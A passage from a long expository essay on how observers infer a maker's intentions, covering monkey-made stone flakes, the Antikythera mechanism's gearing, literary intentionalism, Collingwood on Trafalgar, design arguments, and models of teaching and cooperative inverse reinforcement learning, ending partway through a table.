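The formula classified 55 of the 60 stones correctly (92 percent). Calling every stone a pounder would have been correct for 42 of them (70 percent). The researchers tested the formula on the same stones they had used to fit it, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones. It also had to choose between only two known uses, while the possible uses of stones at ancient sites aren't limited to a known set. Arroyo and colleagues say that archaeologists can often recognise a pounding tool without being able to tell what it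 pounded. When they wrote, Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel was the only Early Stone Age site where anyone had been able to link such tools to nuts, because nut remains had survived beside the pitted stones.

In experimental replication, archaeologists make or use a copy of an object and compare the results with the original. This directly tests which traces an action leaves, as the chimpanzee experiment did. It can also show what an object could do, as the playable replica of the Hohle Fels wing bone did.

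The replica could not show that the maker wanted the notes it produced, since an object can produce notes without having been made for that purpose, as a bottle can. The case for a flute is convincing because music explains several features together: the hollow bone, the notch at the end where a player would blow, and the five pairs of holes and notches that Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe. An animal's bite, or a person boring a hole to hang the bone on a string, could explain a single hole but not the whole arrangement.

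### The finished artefact fallacy

Replication shows that a process could have produced an object, but other processes might have produced it too, a problem archaeologists call equifinality. It affects inferences about minds as well as actions. Masi, Pouydebat and colleagues (2022), in *Free hand hitting of stone-like objects in wild gorillas*, give the example of the Oldowan, an early African style of toolmaking based on small cores and sharp flakes. Some researchers think its makers learned the techniques from each other, and others think individuals mostly worked them out alone. The stones alone cannot easily settle this, because both ways of learning would produce similar stones.

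Equifinality also makes it risky to infer a maker's aim from an object's shape. In 1993 the psychologist William Noble and the archaeologist Iain Davidson warned against what they called the finished artefact fallacy, the mistake of assuming that the form an object had when it was discarded is the form its maker intended. Office workers throw pencils away when they become too short, so an archaeologist who found only the stubs in office bins might wrongly conclude that the workers wanted very short pencils.

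Davidson (2002), in *The Finished Artefact Fallacy*, questions whether makers intended the shape of hand-axes, the large stones worked on both faces that are typical of the Acheulean, the tradition that followed the Oldowan. If the knapper had the finished shape in mind, a hand-axe is evidence of planning, and some researchers have seen it as evidence of language. But each blow also produces a sharp flake. A knapper who wanted the flakes and kept turning the core to find a good place to strike might have made a similar shape without intending to, even though every blow was intentional.

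Dibble and colleagues (2016) describe a related fallacy, that of the "desired end product". They argue that archaeologists' usual assumptions about the forms of stone tools do not fit the evidence from living toolmakers or from excavated stones.

Refitting can sometimes help separate the product from the waste. If the pieces around a core fit together except for the largest flakes, somebody probably carried those flakes away, which suggests that they were what the knapper wanted. The material can also help. In *Touching Language Origins Again*, Davidson recalls that he and Noble came to see bone tools as the best marker of form that a maker had imposed. One reason to agree is that the waste from shaping a bone is much less useful than a sharp stone flake, so the maker is less likely to have shaped the bone just to get the waste.

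### Flakes that monkeys make

Hand-axes raise doubts about which product the knapper wanted. Since 2016, studies of monkeys have raised the same doubt about flakes. The first case came from Serra da Capivara National Park in Brazil, where bearded capuchins smash loose stones against stones embedded in the ground. In *Wild monkeys flake stone tools*, Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues (2016) found that this regularly produces cores and sharp-edged flakes. According to *Monkeys smash stone tool theories* (Morton, 2017), about half the flakes had conchoidal fractures. Archaeologists had associated these smoothly curved breaks, which look like the inside of a shell, with deliberate knapping.

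The capuchins break the stones on purpose, but nobody has seen them use the flakes. Scientific American's *Wild Monkeys’ Stone “Tools” Force a Rethink of Human Uniqueness* reports that they often stop to lick the struck surface, perhaps for the mineral dust. An archaeologist who found only the stones could easily infer that the maker wanted something sharp. The discovery was immediately relevant to Pedra Furada, a site near the capuchins' home where researchers already disagreed about whether people had made the stone objects.

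*Wild macaques challenge the origin of intentional tool production* (Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues, 2023) describes long-tailed macaques at Lobi Bay in Thailand that crack oil palm nuts between a limestone hammer and a boulder. Pieces break off both stones, and many of the resulting flakes fall within the range of Oldowan flakes. According to *Technological Response of Wild Macaques (Macaca fascicularis) to Anthropogenic Change*, people introduced the oil palms only around 2004, so the monkeys produced this record in less than twenty years.

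The third case is the yellow-breasted capuchins of Fazenda Matos, a farm in Brazil. For *Flake production*, Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025) filmed them with automatic cameras. A capuchin stands upright, lifts a stone to head height with both hands and brings it down on a nut, sometimes with a small jump. The researchers also collected all the worked stone within a square metre around the anvil at 11 of the 125 nut-cracking sites they had identified. They found 333 flakes and other fragments and 24 hammerstones, 357 pieces in all. Many of the hammerstones were broken or flaked. The flaked ones had an average of nine scars each, often overlapping, and refitted pieces confirmed that flakes had come off one after another from the same edge.

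One large flake even looked like a retouched tool, meaning a flake that someone had reworked after striking it off. Three small flakes had come off its edge, and both faces were dented. The researchers think a capuchin reused it as a small hammer and knocked off the three flakes by accident, though they did not see this happen.

They then compared the monkeys' stones with those from early human sites, using measures such as core size and the number of scars. The macaque stones fell within the range of Oldowan assemblages, which date from about 2.9 to 1.6 million years ago. The capuchin stones fell within the range of the early Acheulean, which began about 1.7 million years ago and which archaeologists associate with more skilful knapping. But nobody thinks the capuchins are more skilful knappers than the macaques. The capuchins use bigger stones, hit them harder, and have less control over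 where the blow lands.

The monkeys' stones still differ from the Oldowan ones when archaeologists compare whole collections. In the table, a facet is a scar left on the platform by an earlier blow.

| Feature | Monkeys' stones | Oldowan stones | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | more often without facets | more often with facets | facets suggest that the knapper struck a surface left by earlier flakes |
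| Outer face of flakes | more often all cortex | less often all cortex | less cortex suggests a longer sequence of removals |
| Flaked stones | mostly worked on one face | often worked on two or more | a knapper who turns the core can keep finding good edges |
| Angle at the platform's edge | larger and more variable | smaller | flakes are easier to control at sharper angles |

These are differences in frequency. Some of the capuchins' flakes have facets and some of their hammers have scars on two or more faces, so archaeologists may not be able to tell from a single stone which kind of maker produced it.

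### What follows for early human tools

Suppose sharp flakes turn up at 95 percent of places where people knapped fine-grained stone and at 80 percent of places where they only used it to crack nuts. Finding flakes then multiplies the odds of knapping by about 1.2, which is very weak evidence. Finding a thousand flakes at the same spot adds little, because someone who breaks off one flake while cracking nuts is likely to break off many. A flake's platform, bulge and curved break are not three separate clues either, since one hard blow near the edge of a suitable stone produces all of them.

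The oldest finds leave the most doubt about whether flakes were made on purpose. Arroyo and colleagues wrote that the 3.3-million-year-old stones from Lomekwi in Kenya show intentional flaking, but the stones also carry marks of pounding. Proffitt and colleagues (2025) call the record from that period sparse and contentious, and argue that the more pounding damage an assemblage has, the more likely its flakes were a by-product. To show that the makers wanted flakes, archaeologists would then need evidence beyond the flakes and cores themselves.

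Archaeologists have some evidence that Oldowan flakes were more than accidental by-products of cracking nuts. Flakes dominate even the early sites, and the cores often lack the battering that a hammer used on nuts would have. After about two million years ago, toolmakers often chose fine-grained stone for flakes and harder volcanic stone for hammers, which would be odd if they only wanted to crack nuts. Proffitt and colleagues therefore still think that Oldowan toolmakers made flakes on purpose. Cut marks on animal bones can show that somebody used a sharp edge, although researchers dispute the oldest marks, from Dikika in Ethiopia.

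The monkeys also make it easier to explain how toolmaking began. Early human relatives that pounded food would have produced sharp flakes long before they had any use for them, and eventually one individual may have picked up a flake and cut something with it. Hurwitz and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded a wild non-human primate making a sharp-edged tool and then using it. But the ability may not be rare, since Masi and colleagues describe captive tufted capuchins that, without training, struck flakes from a fixed stone and used them to cut their way into puzzle boxes. The evidence of purpose in that case was the cutting, which the researchers could watch.

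### The Antikythera mechanism

Archaeologists are far more certain about the purpose of a lump of corroded bronze that divers recovered in 1901 from a Roman shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera. Its 82 surviving fragments contain 30 gearwheels. Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues (2006), in *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism*, date it to between 150 and 100 BC from the style of its lettering. Its user probably turned it by hand, and pointers on its dials showed the positions of the Sun and Moon and predicted eclipses.

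The numbers of teeth on the gears reveal what the machine calculated. Freeth (2009), in *Decoding an Ancient Computer*, explains that one turn of a 64-tooth gear, representing a year, makes a 38-tooth gear turn 64/38 times. Two more pairs of gears complete the calculation:

64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19

The last gear therefore turns 254 times in 19 years, once for each time the Moon returns to the same place among the stars. Those 19 years also contain 235 lunar months, counted from new moon to new moon. The Babylonians knew this cycle, now called the Metonic cycle after the Greek astronomer Meton. Since 127 is prime and 254 is twice 127, a gear train can produce the ratio of 254 to 19 exactly only if the number of teeth on some gear is 127 or a multiple of it.

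The largest gear at the back of the machine has 223 teeth, a prime number. This matches the Saros cycle of 223 lunar months, after which the Sun, Moon and Earth return to nearly the same arrangement and a very similar series of eclipses begins. The gear had no function in earlier reconstructions, but in the 2006 model it helps to drive the eclipse dial.

That dial supplies separate evidence. Freeth and colleagues could see 48 of its divisions and calculated from their spacing that the whole spiral had 223. Sixteen of the surviving divisions contain small groups of letters, with Σ for an eclipse of the Moon (*Selene*) and Η for one of the Sun (*Helios*). They compared this pattern with the eclipses that took place between 400 and 1 BC. It matched exactly from 121 starting months, only about one in 40 of the nearly 5,000 lunar months in that period.

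The inscriptions support the same reading. Scientific American's *An Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculation Machine Reveals New Secrets* recounts that the philologist Albert Rehm found the numbers 19, 76 and 223 on one fragment in 1905 and 1906. The number 76 belongs to a Greek refinement of the 19-year cycle. A century later, X-rays revealed the words "spiral divided into 235 sections", which describe the other large dial on the back.

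### A gear with 53 teeth

Two of the gears have 53 teeth, an awkward number to mark out on a disc. The explanation lies in the Moon's changing speed. The Moon moves more slowly when it is far from the Earth, and the farthest point of its orbit, the apogee, itself creeps round the sky. The Moon returns to its apogee 239 times in 223 lunar months. To find how fast the apogee moves, one subtracts the Moon's yearly returns to its apogee from its yearly circuits of the stars:

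254/19 − (235/19) × (239/223) = 477/4237

This is one turn in about 8.9 years. Since 477 is 9 × 53 and 53 is prime, a gear train can reproduce the result exactly only if it includes a gear whose tooth count is a multiple of 53. The two 53-tooth gears cancel each other out in the train that leads to the eclipse dial, so a maker who wanted only to predict eclipses would have had no reason to include them.

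Nearby, a pin on one gear fits into a slot in another whose axis is about 1.1 millimetres away. This offset makes the second gear alternately speed up and slow down, as the Moon does. The swing is about 6.5 degrees either way, compared with the 5.9 or 4.5 degrees implied by the two estimates that Ptolemy attributes to the astronomer Hipparchos. Freeth and colleagues think the difference is within the error of measuring such small parts.

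This evidence is stronger than the evidence from the flakes, where one rival explanation produces all the features at once. Here, the features are independent under any rival explanation. If the machine were a clock or a toy, for example, nothing would connect the teeth on a hidden gear with the spacing of a dial, the letters on it and the pin in its slot. If each of these four features had a 1 in 50 chance of fitting the Moon's movements by accident, all four would fit by accident about once in six million cases.

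The fit is not quite as impressive as such a calculation suggests, because the researchers had some freedom in reconstructing the gears. Many gears are incomplete, so they had to estimate the number of teeth, and the 2006 model adds five gears that have not survived. The inference also relies on the principle of charity, assuming that the maker was trying to get the astronomy right.

Researchers have been sure of an object's general purpose and still been wrong about its parts. Freeth, Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Calendars with Olympiad display and eclipse prediction on the Antikythera Mechanism*, identified one small dial as a calendar of the Olympic and other games. They remark that researchers had radically revised the functions assigned to nearly all the dials since Derek de Solla Price's pioneering 1974 study.

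The front of the machine is the least certain part, because most of its gears are missing. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs a display of the planets there. The best clue is the number 462 in an inscription about Venus. It fits a cycle in which Venus returns 289 times to the same position relative to the Sun in 462 years. The Babylonians had a similar cycle of 1,151 years, but 1,151 is prime and would have required a gear with at least that many teeth. Small gears can reproduce the 462-year cycle, because 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. This suggests the designer chose the cycle because it suited a machine. The inscription is good evidence that the front displayed Venus, but much weaker evidence for any particular arrangement of gears. The 2021 model also includes a pointer for the places where the Moon can be eclipsed,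 though the researchers say no direct physical evidence supports it.

The gears also give little evidence of why anyone wanted the machine. Freeth and colleagues (2006) mention that the Greeks used calendars to time farm work and festivals, and often took eclipses as omens. An owner might have cared about any of these things, or enjoyed impressing visitors.

### Was the year lunar or solar?

The Antikythera mechanism has a calendar ring around its front dial. Beneath the ring is a circle of small holes, which probably held a pin that fixed the ring in position. If there was one hole for each day, a total of 365 would indicate the Egyptian year, which is close to the solar year, while 354 would indicate a lunar year of twelve months. Only part of the ring survives, in several displaced pieces, so researchers have to estimate the total. In 2006 Freeth and colleagues concluded that the spacing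 fitted 365. In 2020 Budiselic and colleagues published more precise measurements of 81 holes and argued for 354, but their 99 percent confidence interval ran from 346.8 to 367.2, which includes both totals.

Woan and Bayley (2024), in *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, reanalysed those measurements with Bayes' rule. The surviving holes are about 1.37 millimetres apart, so a ring with 365 of them would have a radius of about 79.5 millimetres and one with 354 about 77.1. The curvature of the surviving pieces can therefore help distinguish the two counts. The middle of the longest piece, which has 37 holes, would bulge about 0.12 millimetres further from a straight line between its ends if it came from the smaller ring.

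A difference that small is detectable because the maker kept the holes very close to a true circle. Woan and Bayley estimate that a typical hole is off by 0.028 millimetres towards or away from the centre, and by 0.129 millimetres along the circle. The maker probably scratched the circle with dividers and then punched the holes along the groove, measuring each gap separately. Budiselic and colleagues had not used this difference, and when Woan and Bayley also ignored it, their uncertainty about the number of holes roughly tripled.

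Their model has 22 unknown quantities, including the number of holes, the radius, the two kinds of error, and the shift and rotation of each usable piece. They worked out which combinations of values fit the measurements, then averaged over every quantity except the number of holes. Before seeing the data, they treated every number of holes as equally likely, so the result does not depend on any view about ancient calendars.

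The estimate was 355.2 holes, with a 99 percent probability that the true number lies between 351.6 and 358.9. Leaving out the shortest pieces and the holes next to a crack, which may have moved, lowered the estimate to 354.1. On the full data, 354 holes are about 229 times as probable as 360, and 365 is not plausible. But the analysis does not single out 354, because if the number was whole, the full data give 355 a probability of 28 percent and 354 only 19 percent, while the reduced data put 354 first with 27 percent. Someone who is sure that the holes counted the days of either a lunar or an Egyptian year can be almost certain that the year was lunar, but that confidence depends partly on having only those two calendars to choose between, as well as on the holes.

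The result also assumes that the holes were evenly spaced, and it conflicts with the Egyptian month names on the ring. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) keeps the 365 holes. If that count is right, the user had to move the ring by one day every four years, because the Egyptian calendar has no leap years. The researchers built working models and often forgot whether they had already moved the ring. They concluded that the original must have had another dial, now lost, to remind the user. Their experience shows that such a dial would have been useful, but the maker may never have noticed the problem, or may have expected the owner to keep notes.

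## Is what a thing is good for the same as what its maker wanted?

The researchers who decoded the Antikythera mechanism worked out what it could calculate and took that to be its purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks people interpret all objects this way. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), he uses the same machine as an example and argues that the proof it was a planetarium is that it would have been a good one.

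His other example is the *cerce*, a device medieval builders used to build cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was a movable support for the stones. John Fitchen later concluded that it was only an adjustable template, because as a support it would have been too weak when extended and would have left irregularities that the vaults do not have. Fitchen's first reason relies on what Dennett calls optimality, the assumption that a tool suits its purpose. A builder who wanted a support would probably not have made such a bad one. The second is closer to event reconstruction, since it concerns the traces the device would have left.

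What an object does best may not be what its maker wanted it for. Dennett remarks that old flat-irons now compare much better with other bookends than with other irons. An archaeologist who asked only what the object does best could conclude that its maker wanted a bookend. The smooth, pointed sole and the handle are better clues, because an iron needs them and a bookend does not. Dennett also mentions the argument that the Acheulean hand-axe was a missile because it seems badly designed for holding and chopping. That argument depends on somebody having wanted the shape, which Davidson doubts.

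### Who decides what a thing is for?

Someone may try to invent an alarm clock and end up with something useful only as a paperweight. Dennett argues that an inventor is just another user, who often knows more about the device than others but has no final say over what it is for. Even if Alan Turing and John von Neumann had disowned the use of their computing machine as a word processor, it would still be a very good one. Current users have no final say either, because they don't know everything about the object and their needs can change. Dennett concludes that the question of what a thing is for need not have one right answer.

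He accepts that an inventor may have had a definite purpose, and that this can be a historical fact, but he thinks it may reveal little about what the object can do now. An archaeologist can agree with him so far and still want to know what the inventor intended.

Dennett also claims that there is sometimes no fact about what someone intended. He once umpired a baseball game in which he shouted "safe" while signalling "out" with his thumb, and he could not say which he had meant. He decided to go by the word because he was better at speaking than at signalling, but anyone else could have reasoned the same way. A brain scan might not have helped, because it could have revealed both intentions, and any record of an intention in the brain would itself need interpreting. He similarly argues that designers' opinions are useful evidence about a robot's ambiguous behaviour, but that its design may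 since have changed in ways they did not foresee.

The umpire's case is unusual because he had a split second to act. Someone who spends a month building a clock makes hundreds of choices, and most of them will fit one purpose much better than any other. Dennett's argument is therefore a reason to expect some uncertainty about the finer details of what a maker intended, but only a weak reason to doubt that makers usually have intentions.

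Psychologists who study how people classify objects have often given the maker a larger role. Bloom's *Intention, history, and artifact concepts* (1996) proposes that people count something as a chair if its appearance and possible uses are best explained by someone having tried to make a chair and succeeded. This account includes a broken chair but excludes a rock that happens to be the right height to sit on. Kelemen and Carey (2007) go further and treat the function the designer originally intended as the object's essence. They also reject Dennett's view that there may be no fact of the matter about what someone intended.

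In an experiment published in 2001, Adee Matan and Susan Carey told people about objects made for one purpose, such as making tea, and now used by someone else for another, such as watering flowers. Adults and six-year-olds tended to name the object after its original purpose, while four-year-olds were less consistent. This supports Kelemen and Carey's account of how people think, but it can't refute Dennett, who could agree that people call the object a teapot and still say that it is now for watering flowers.

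Bloom's account is more useful than optimality for inferring a maker's goals, because with it we look for the intention that would explain the object's features. The flat-iron's pointed sole is evidence of that intention even if nobody has ironed with it for a century.

### Poems and puddings

Dennett took his argument about inventors from literary criticism. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a work of literature. They were partly reacting against the Romantic emphasis on the poet's own feelings, according to Patterson's *Intention* (1990).

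Wimsatt and Beardsley first ask how a critic could find out what a poet was trying to do. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows it, but otherwise the critic has to look outside the poem for evidence of an intention that never took effect. They compare a poem to a pudding or a machine, which people judge by whether it works. The critic Ananda Coomaraswamy had suggested that critics should judge a work artistically by whether the artist achieved their aims, and morally by whether it was worth making. Wimsatt and Beardsley replied that a skilful murder would pass the artistic test as well as a skilful poem.

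They also distinguish public evidence about a poem's meaning, such as grammar, dictionaries and the rest of the culture, from private evidence, such as letters, diaries and reported conversations. They allow for an intermediate kind, such as the special meaning a word had for the poet's circle. Their example is a stanza by John Donne in which the "moving" of the earth brings harm and fear, but a greater movement of the heavenly spheres is innocent. A critic who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy thought Donne meant the earth's motion round the Sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley argue that he must be describing an earthquake, because the earth's motion round the Sun is smooth and never stops, whereas people in the poem wonder what the movement "did and meant", as they would after an event.

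E. D. Hirsch gave the best-known reply in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). He argued that words alone usually allow several readings, so without the author's meaning as a standard, nobody could call one reading more correct than another. For Hirsch, a text's meaning is what the author meant by it, while its significance is how that meaning relates to a reader's concerns, and this relation can change from one century to the next. In *Deep Interpretation*, Danto similarly says the central hypothesis of ordinary interpretation is about how the author would have said the text should be read. Such a hypothesis also helps settle what belongs to the work. For example, the index of Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* retells a mystery instead of helping readers navigate the book, so it is part of the fiction.

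An intentionalist can accept everything Wimsatt and Beardsley say about the earthquake. Donne knew English and chose his words for readers who knew it too, so the public meaning of those words is strong evidence of what he meant. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when a private document contradicts the best reading of the text. A critic judging the poem may be right to ignore the document, but someone who wants to know what Donne intended has no reason to ignore it. Wimsatt and Beardsley treat practical messages differently from poems, since practical messages succeed only if the reader infers the intention correctly.

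### Nelson's plan and Villeneuve's

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who was also an archaeologist of Roman Britain, argued in *An Autobiography* (1939) that we can tell what someone was trying to do only if they succeeded. He thought that readers must know what question a philosopher's statement answers in order to understand it, but that their only evidence of the question is usually the answer itself. For example, he argued that if Leibniz had made a complete mess of a problem, no one could tell what the problem had been.

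Collingwood applied the same reasoning to the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. Historians can work out Horatio Nelson's plan from the way he fought, because he won. Pierre-Charles Villeneuve, who commanded the French and Spanish fleet, failed to carry out his plan, so Collingwood says no one will ever know what it was. He adds that even Nelson's original orders could not show that Nelson kept to them, since he might have changed his mind at the last moment.

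Written evidence survives for both plans. Nelson set his out on 9 October, twelve days before the battle, and The Spectator (1913) reported that the original in his handwriting still existed. Royal Collection Trust's *Fair copy of memoranda issued by Lord Nelson regarding tactics* describes a copy signed by Nelson's second-in-command, Vice-Admiral Cuthbert Collingwood, that went to the captain of HMS *Prince*. Nelson planned for 40 ships, in two lines of 16 with a separate squadron of eight. They were to break the enemy's line and win before the ships at its head could turn back to help. On the day he had 27 ships and attacked in two columns.

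An observer who knew only what happened in the battle could work out that Nelson meant to break the line, but could not know about the third group of ships. The observer would also miss Nelson's instructions for events that might never happen, because a battle shows only one of the possible courses a plan covers. The text in War Times Journal, for example, includes separate orders for what to do if the leading enemy ships turned back through the wind or away from it. Winning also doesn't show how large a victory the winner wanted. Nelson said that morning that he would not be satisfied with fewer than 20 enemy ships, and the British captured or destroyed 18.

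Writers were still arguing in 1913 about whether Nelson had fought according to his memorandum. So Collingwood was right that written orders do not establish what a commander did, but the dispute also shows that we cannot infer his plan from his victory alone.

Collingwood was wrong about Villeneuve. In December 1804, Villeneuve had warned his captains in writing that the enemy would not form a parallel line but would try to cut through theirs and surround the ships at the rear. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Plan of the Commencement of the Battle of Trafalgar* explains that he foresaw Nelson's tactics and would have preferred two columns that could support each other, but abandoned this for a single line. *The Enemy at Trafalgar* provides more evidence, describing the battle as far as possible in the words of Villeneuve and his officers.

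A weaker and more plausible version of Collingwood's claim is that when a plan fails and no documents survive, it is hard to distinguish what the maker intended from what went wrong. Robert Southey's 1813 biography of Nelson, which History Weblog's *New Naval Tactics at Trafalgar* (2018) reproduces, may contain a mistake of this kind. Southey describes the enemy fleet as a double line, with every other ship set to windward of its neighbours, and praises this as Villeneuve's original plan of defence. If Villeneuve had ordered a single line, the ships were probably staggered because they struggled to keep their places, and Southey mistook this for his plan.

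Even without documents, people can sometimes infer the aim of a failed attempt. After the agent in the maze had wasted its key, people could still tell which gem it wanted.

### Rebuilding the maker's problem

Collingwood had become interested in failed works while walking past the Albert Memorial in London, which he found hideous, and wondering what its architect had been trying to do. The art historian Michael Baxandall developed a method for answering such questions in *Patterns of Intention* (1985). He reconstructs the problem the maker faced and the means available, then asks how the object would have been a sensible solution.

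His first case is the Forth Bridge in Scotland, which Benjamin Baker helped to design and which opened in 1890. Baxandall separates the general task, building a bridge, from what he calls the brief, the particular conditions Baker had to meet. The water was deep, tall ships had to pass underneath, and a storm had brought down the nearby Tay Bridge in 1879 with a train on it, so wind resistance mattered a great deal. Baker's resources included a new supply of good steel and earlier examples of cantilevers, beams that project from a support at one end. These conditions and resources explain much of the bridge's odd shape. Knowing only that it was good for carrying trains would not explain why it looks so different from other railway bridges.

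No client gave Pablo Picasso a brief for his 1910 portrait of his dealer, Daniel-Henry Kahnweiler. Baxandall therefore infers one from the problems that painters of the time were discussing, such as how to show solid objects on a flat canvas without pretending that the canvas isn't flat. This is riskier, because Picasso chose which problems to take up and the main evidence of his choice is the painting.

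Baxandall uses "intention" to mean a relation between an object and its circumstances, which he describes by assuming that the maker acted rationally. He does not claim to recover what went through Baker's or Picasso's mind. His method is thus a form of inverse planning, with the principle of charity built in. It improves on Collingwood's because much of the evidence for the problem, such as the depth of the Forth, is independent of the solution and of whether it worked.

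### When nobody knows anything about the maker

Some things are good for a purpose that nobody intended. An eye is good for seeing because natural selection favoured animals that saw better. Dennett imagines sending Martian biologists a laying hen, a Pekingese dog, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and asking which ones breeders had altered. The Martians could work out what many of the animals' features were good for and still misjudge which animals had been bred. They might think the swallow was a pet, for example, because it likes to nest on buildings.

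William Paley argued in 1802 that, just as a watch found on a heath must have had a maker, the eye must have had one too. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects to this argument in "The Design Argument" (2004). To compare design with a rival explanation, an observer needs the probability of the object given a designer, which depends on what the designer wanted and could do:

P(object | designer) = Σ P(object | aims, abilities) × P(aims, abilities | designer)

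The sum runs over every combination of aims and abilities the designer might have had. Sober argues that without independent knowledge of those aims and abilities, we can't assign a value to the second factor, and so can't calculate the sum.

Suppose explorers find a ring of stones on another planet, and know that frost produces such a ring at one site in 1,000. If a designer would certainly have made a ring there, the ring favours design by 1,000 to 1. If a designer would have made one at only one site in 10,000, it favours frost by 10 to 1. The explorers cannot work out which figure to use just from the hypothesis that somebody designed the ring. If they assume that the designer wanted exactly this ring, someone else could just as well assume an unknown natural process that always makes one.

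Sober's objection also applies to some arguments against design. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that no sensible designer would have given the panda its clumsy "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone. Sober replies that Gould does not know what a designer of pandas would have wanted either.

Archaeologists avoid Sober's objection because they have independent evidence about human makers. They know roughly what ancient people ate, which materials they could work and how strong their hands were. They can also make replicas to estimate what a person with a given aim would have produced. They know less about earlier makers. Nobody is sure which species made the stones from Lomekwi, so the objection has some force there, though far less than against an argument about a designer we know nothing about.

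Richard Swinburne, who defends the argument from design, tries to supply the missing knowledge in *The Existence of God*. His hypothesis is that there is a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who would have reason to make an orderly world with people in it. This gives the probability a value, but it also makes the hypothesis more specific than the claim that there is some designer, and it invites the objection that a good God would have had reason to prevent a lot of suffering.

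Other philosophers reply that Sober's rule is too strict because it would forbid ordinary inferences that are clearly sound. If the explorers had found an engine instead of a ring, they would surely have inferred a maker before learning anything about its wishes. These philosophers think an assumption about the maker can be supported by how well it helps explain the evidence as a whole. Some of them still reject the design argument because they think it fits the evidence badly. The engine is a less clear counterexample than it seems, because the explorers would be relying on what they know about human makers. They would recognise the engine because they know what engines do and why creatures that need to move things might build one.

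### Could a child have painted that?

Many visitors to art galleries say that a child could have made the abstract paintings. Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011), in *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, tested whether people confuse abstract art by professionals with paintings by children and animals. They took 30 works by abstract expressionists, such as Mark Rothko and Cy Twombly, and paired each with a painting by a child, ape, monkey or elephant that matched it in at least two respects, such as colour and brushstroke. Participants chose which painting in each pair they liked more and which was the better work of art. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct labels naming the makers, and some had the labels swapped.

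The participants were 72 students, 40 of psychology and 32 of studio art. According to the blog post *What's Behind Abstract Art* (2011), the psychology students preferred the artist's work 56 percent of the time and the art students 62 percent. That is about 17 and 19 of the 30 pairs, compared with the 15 expected from guessing. Both groups also tended to judge the artists' paintings as better, even when the labels were reversed.

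The students' reasons suggest they were responding to signs of a plan. In an interview with HuffPost (2011), the researchers said that people who chose an artist's work were far more likely to call it intentional or planned, while those who chose a child's or an animal's tended to mention the colours or brushstrokes. These reasons are weaker evidence than the choices, since people may have decided which painting they preferred and then looked for a respectable reason.

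Participants in this experiment did not have to say who had made a painting, so it tested only indirectly whether they could tell artists' paintings from those by children and animals. Winner (2018) describes a follow-up that showed the pictures one at a time without mentioning children or animals. Participants rated qualities such as visual structure and how intentional the work seemed, and they rated the artists' paintings higher on both. In a later study by Jenny Nissel and colleagues, which the British Psychological Society reported, even children aged four to seven could distinguish the two kinds, since they consistently preferred the paintings by children and animals and thought them better. All these studies came from the same group at Boston College, so they are not independent replications.

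The comparison also gives the artists an advantage, because dealers, critics and curators had already selected their paintings and may have favoured works that look deliberate. A student who picked the Rothko may therefore have recognised signs of planning without being able to say what Rothko was planning.

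## What changes when the maker expects to be interpreted?

A painter who shows a picture in a gallery expects people to look at it and wonder what it means. Most of the methods so far ignore such expectations and treat each action as aimed only at the goal. But a maker who expects an observer may also choose actions for what they will suggest, either to help the observer or to mislead them.

### Showing and doing

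Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who is teaching a beginner may make a point of washing their hands after touching the raw meat, so that the beginner learns to keep it away from other food. In the researchers' model, the teacher imagines an observer who infers goals from ordinary behaviour, and favours paths that would lead this observer to the right answer:

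P(path | goal, teaching) ∝ P(goal | path)^α

The number α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the clearest paths.

Suppose a walker stands in the middle of the bottom row of a grid. Café A is two squares to the left and four up, and café B is two squares to the right and four up. If she wants A and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she is equally likely to start by going left or up (47 percent each), because both moves begin a shortest path. An observer who initially thought she was equally likely to want either café would give A a probability of 88 percent after a step left and 50 percent after a step up. If she were teaching the observer her goal and applied the rule to her first step with α = 5, she would go left 94 percent of the time. If the observer knows that she is teaching, a step left makes A more than 99.9 percent likely.

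Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave like this. In one experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing a partner took the more revealing route on an average of 1.8 trials out of 3, compared with 1.1 for the others. They did this even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway.

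In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People who were only doing the task took an efficient route. Those who were teaching wandered over the safe colours and went back and forth between them, returning to squares 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 for those only doing the task. Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so the experiment gives little idea of how much people would sacrifice to teach.

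A standard IRL algorithm recovered the tiles' values better from the teachers' paths than from the paths of people who were just doing the task, even though it assumed that the teachers were just doing the task too. Someone who heads straight for the goal provides no evidence about a safe colour she had no reason to cross.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe teaching and learning as a game between a human and a robot. It has states, transitions and a discount rate, like an MDP, but both players act, and the reward for each step is

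R(s, human's action, robot's action; θ)

Here θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over it. Both receive the same reward, so the robot is rewarded when the human gets coffee, not for getting coffee itself. The robot can help more if it knows θ, so the human has a reason to teach it even without a separate reward for teaching.

In the researchers' example, a human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the human values each paperclip at 0.49 and each staple at 0.51.

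| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
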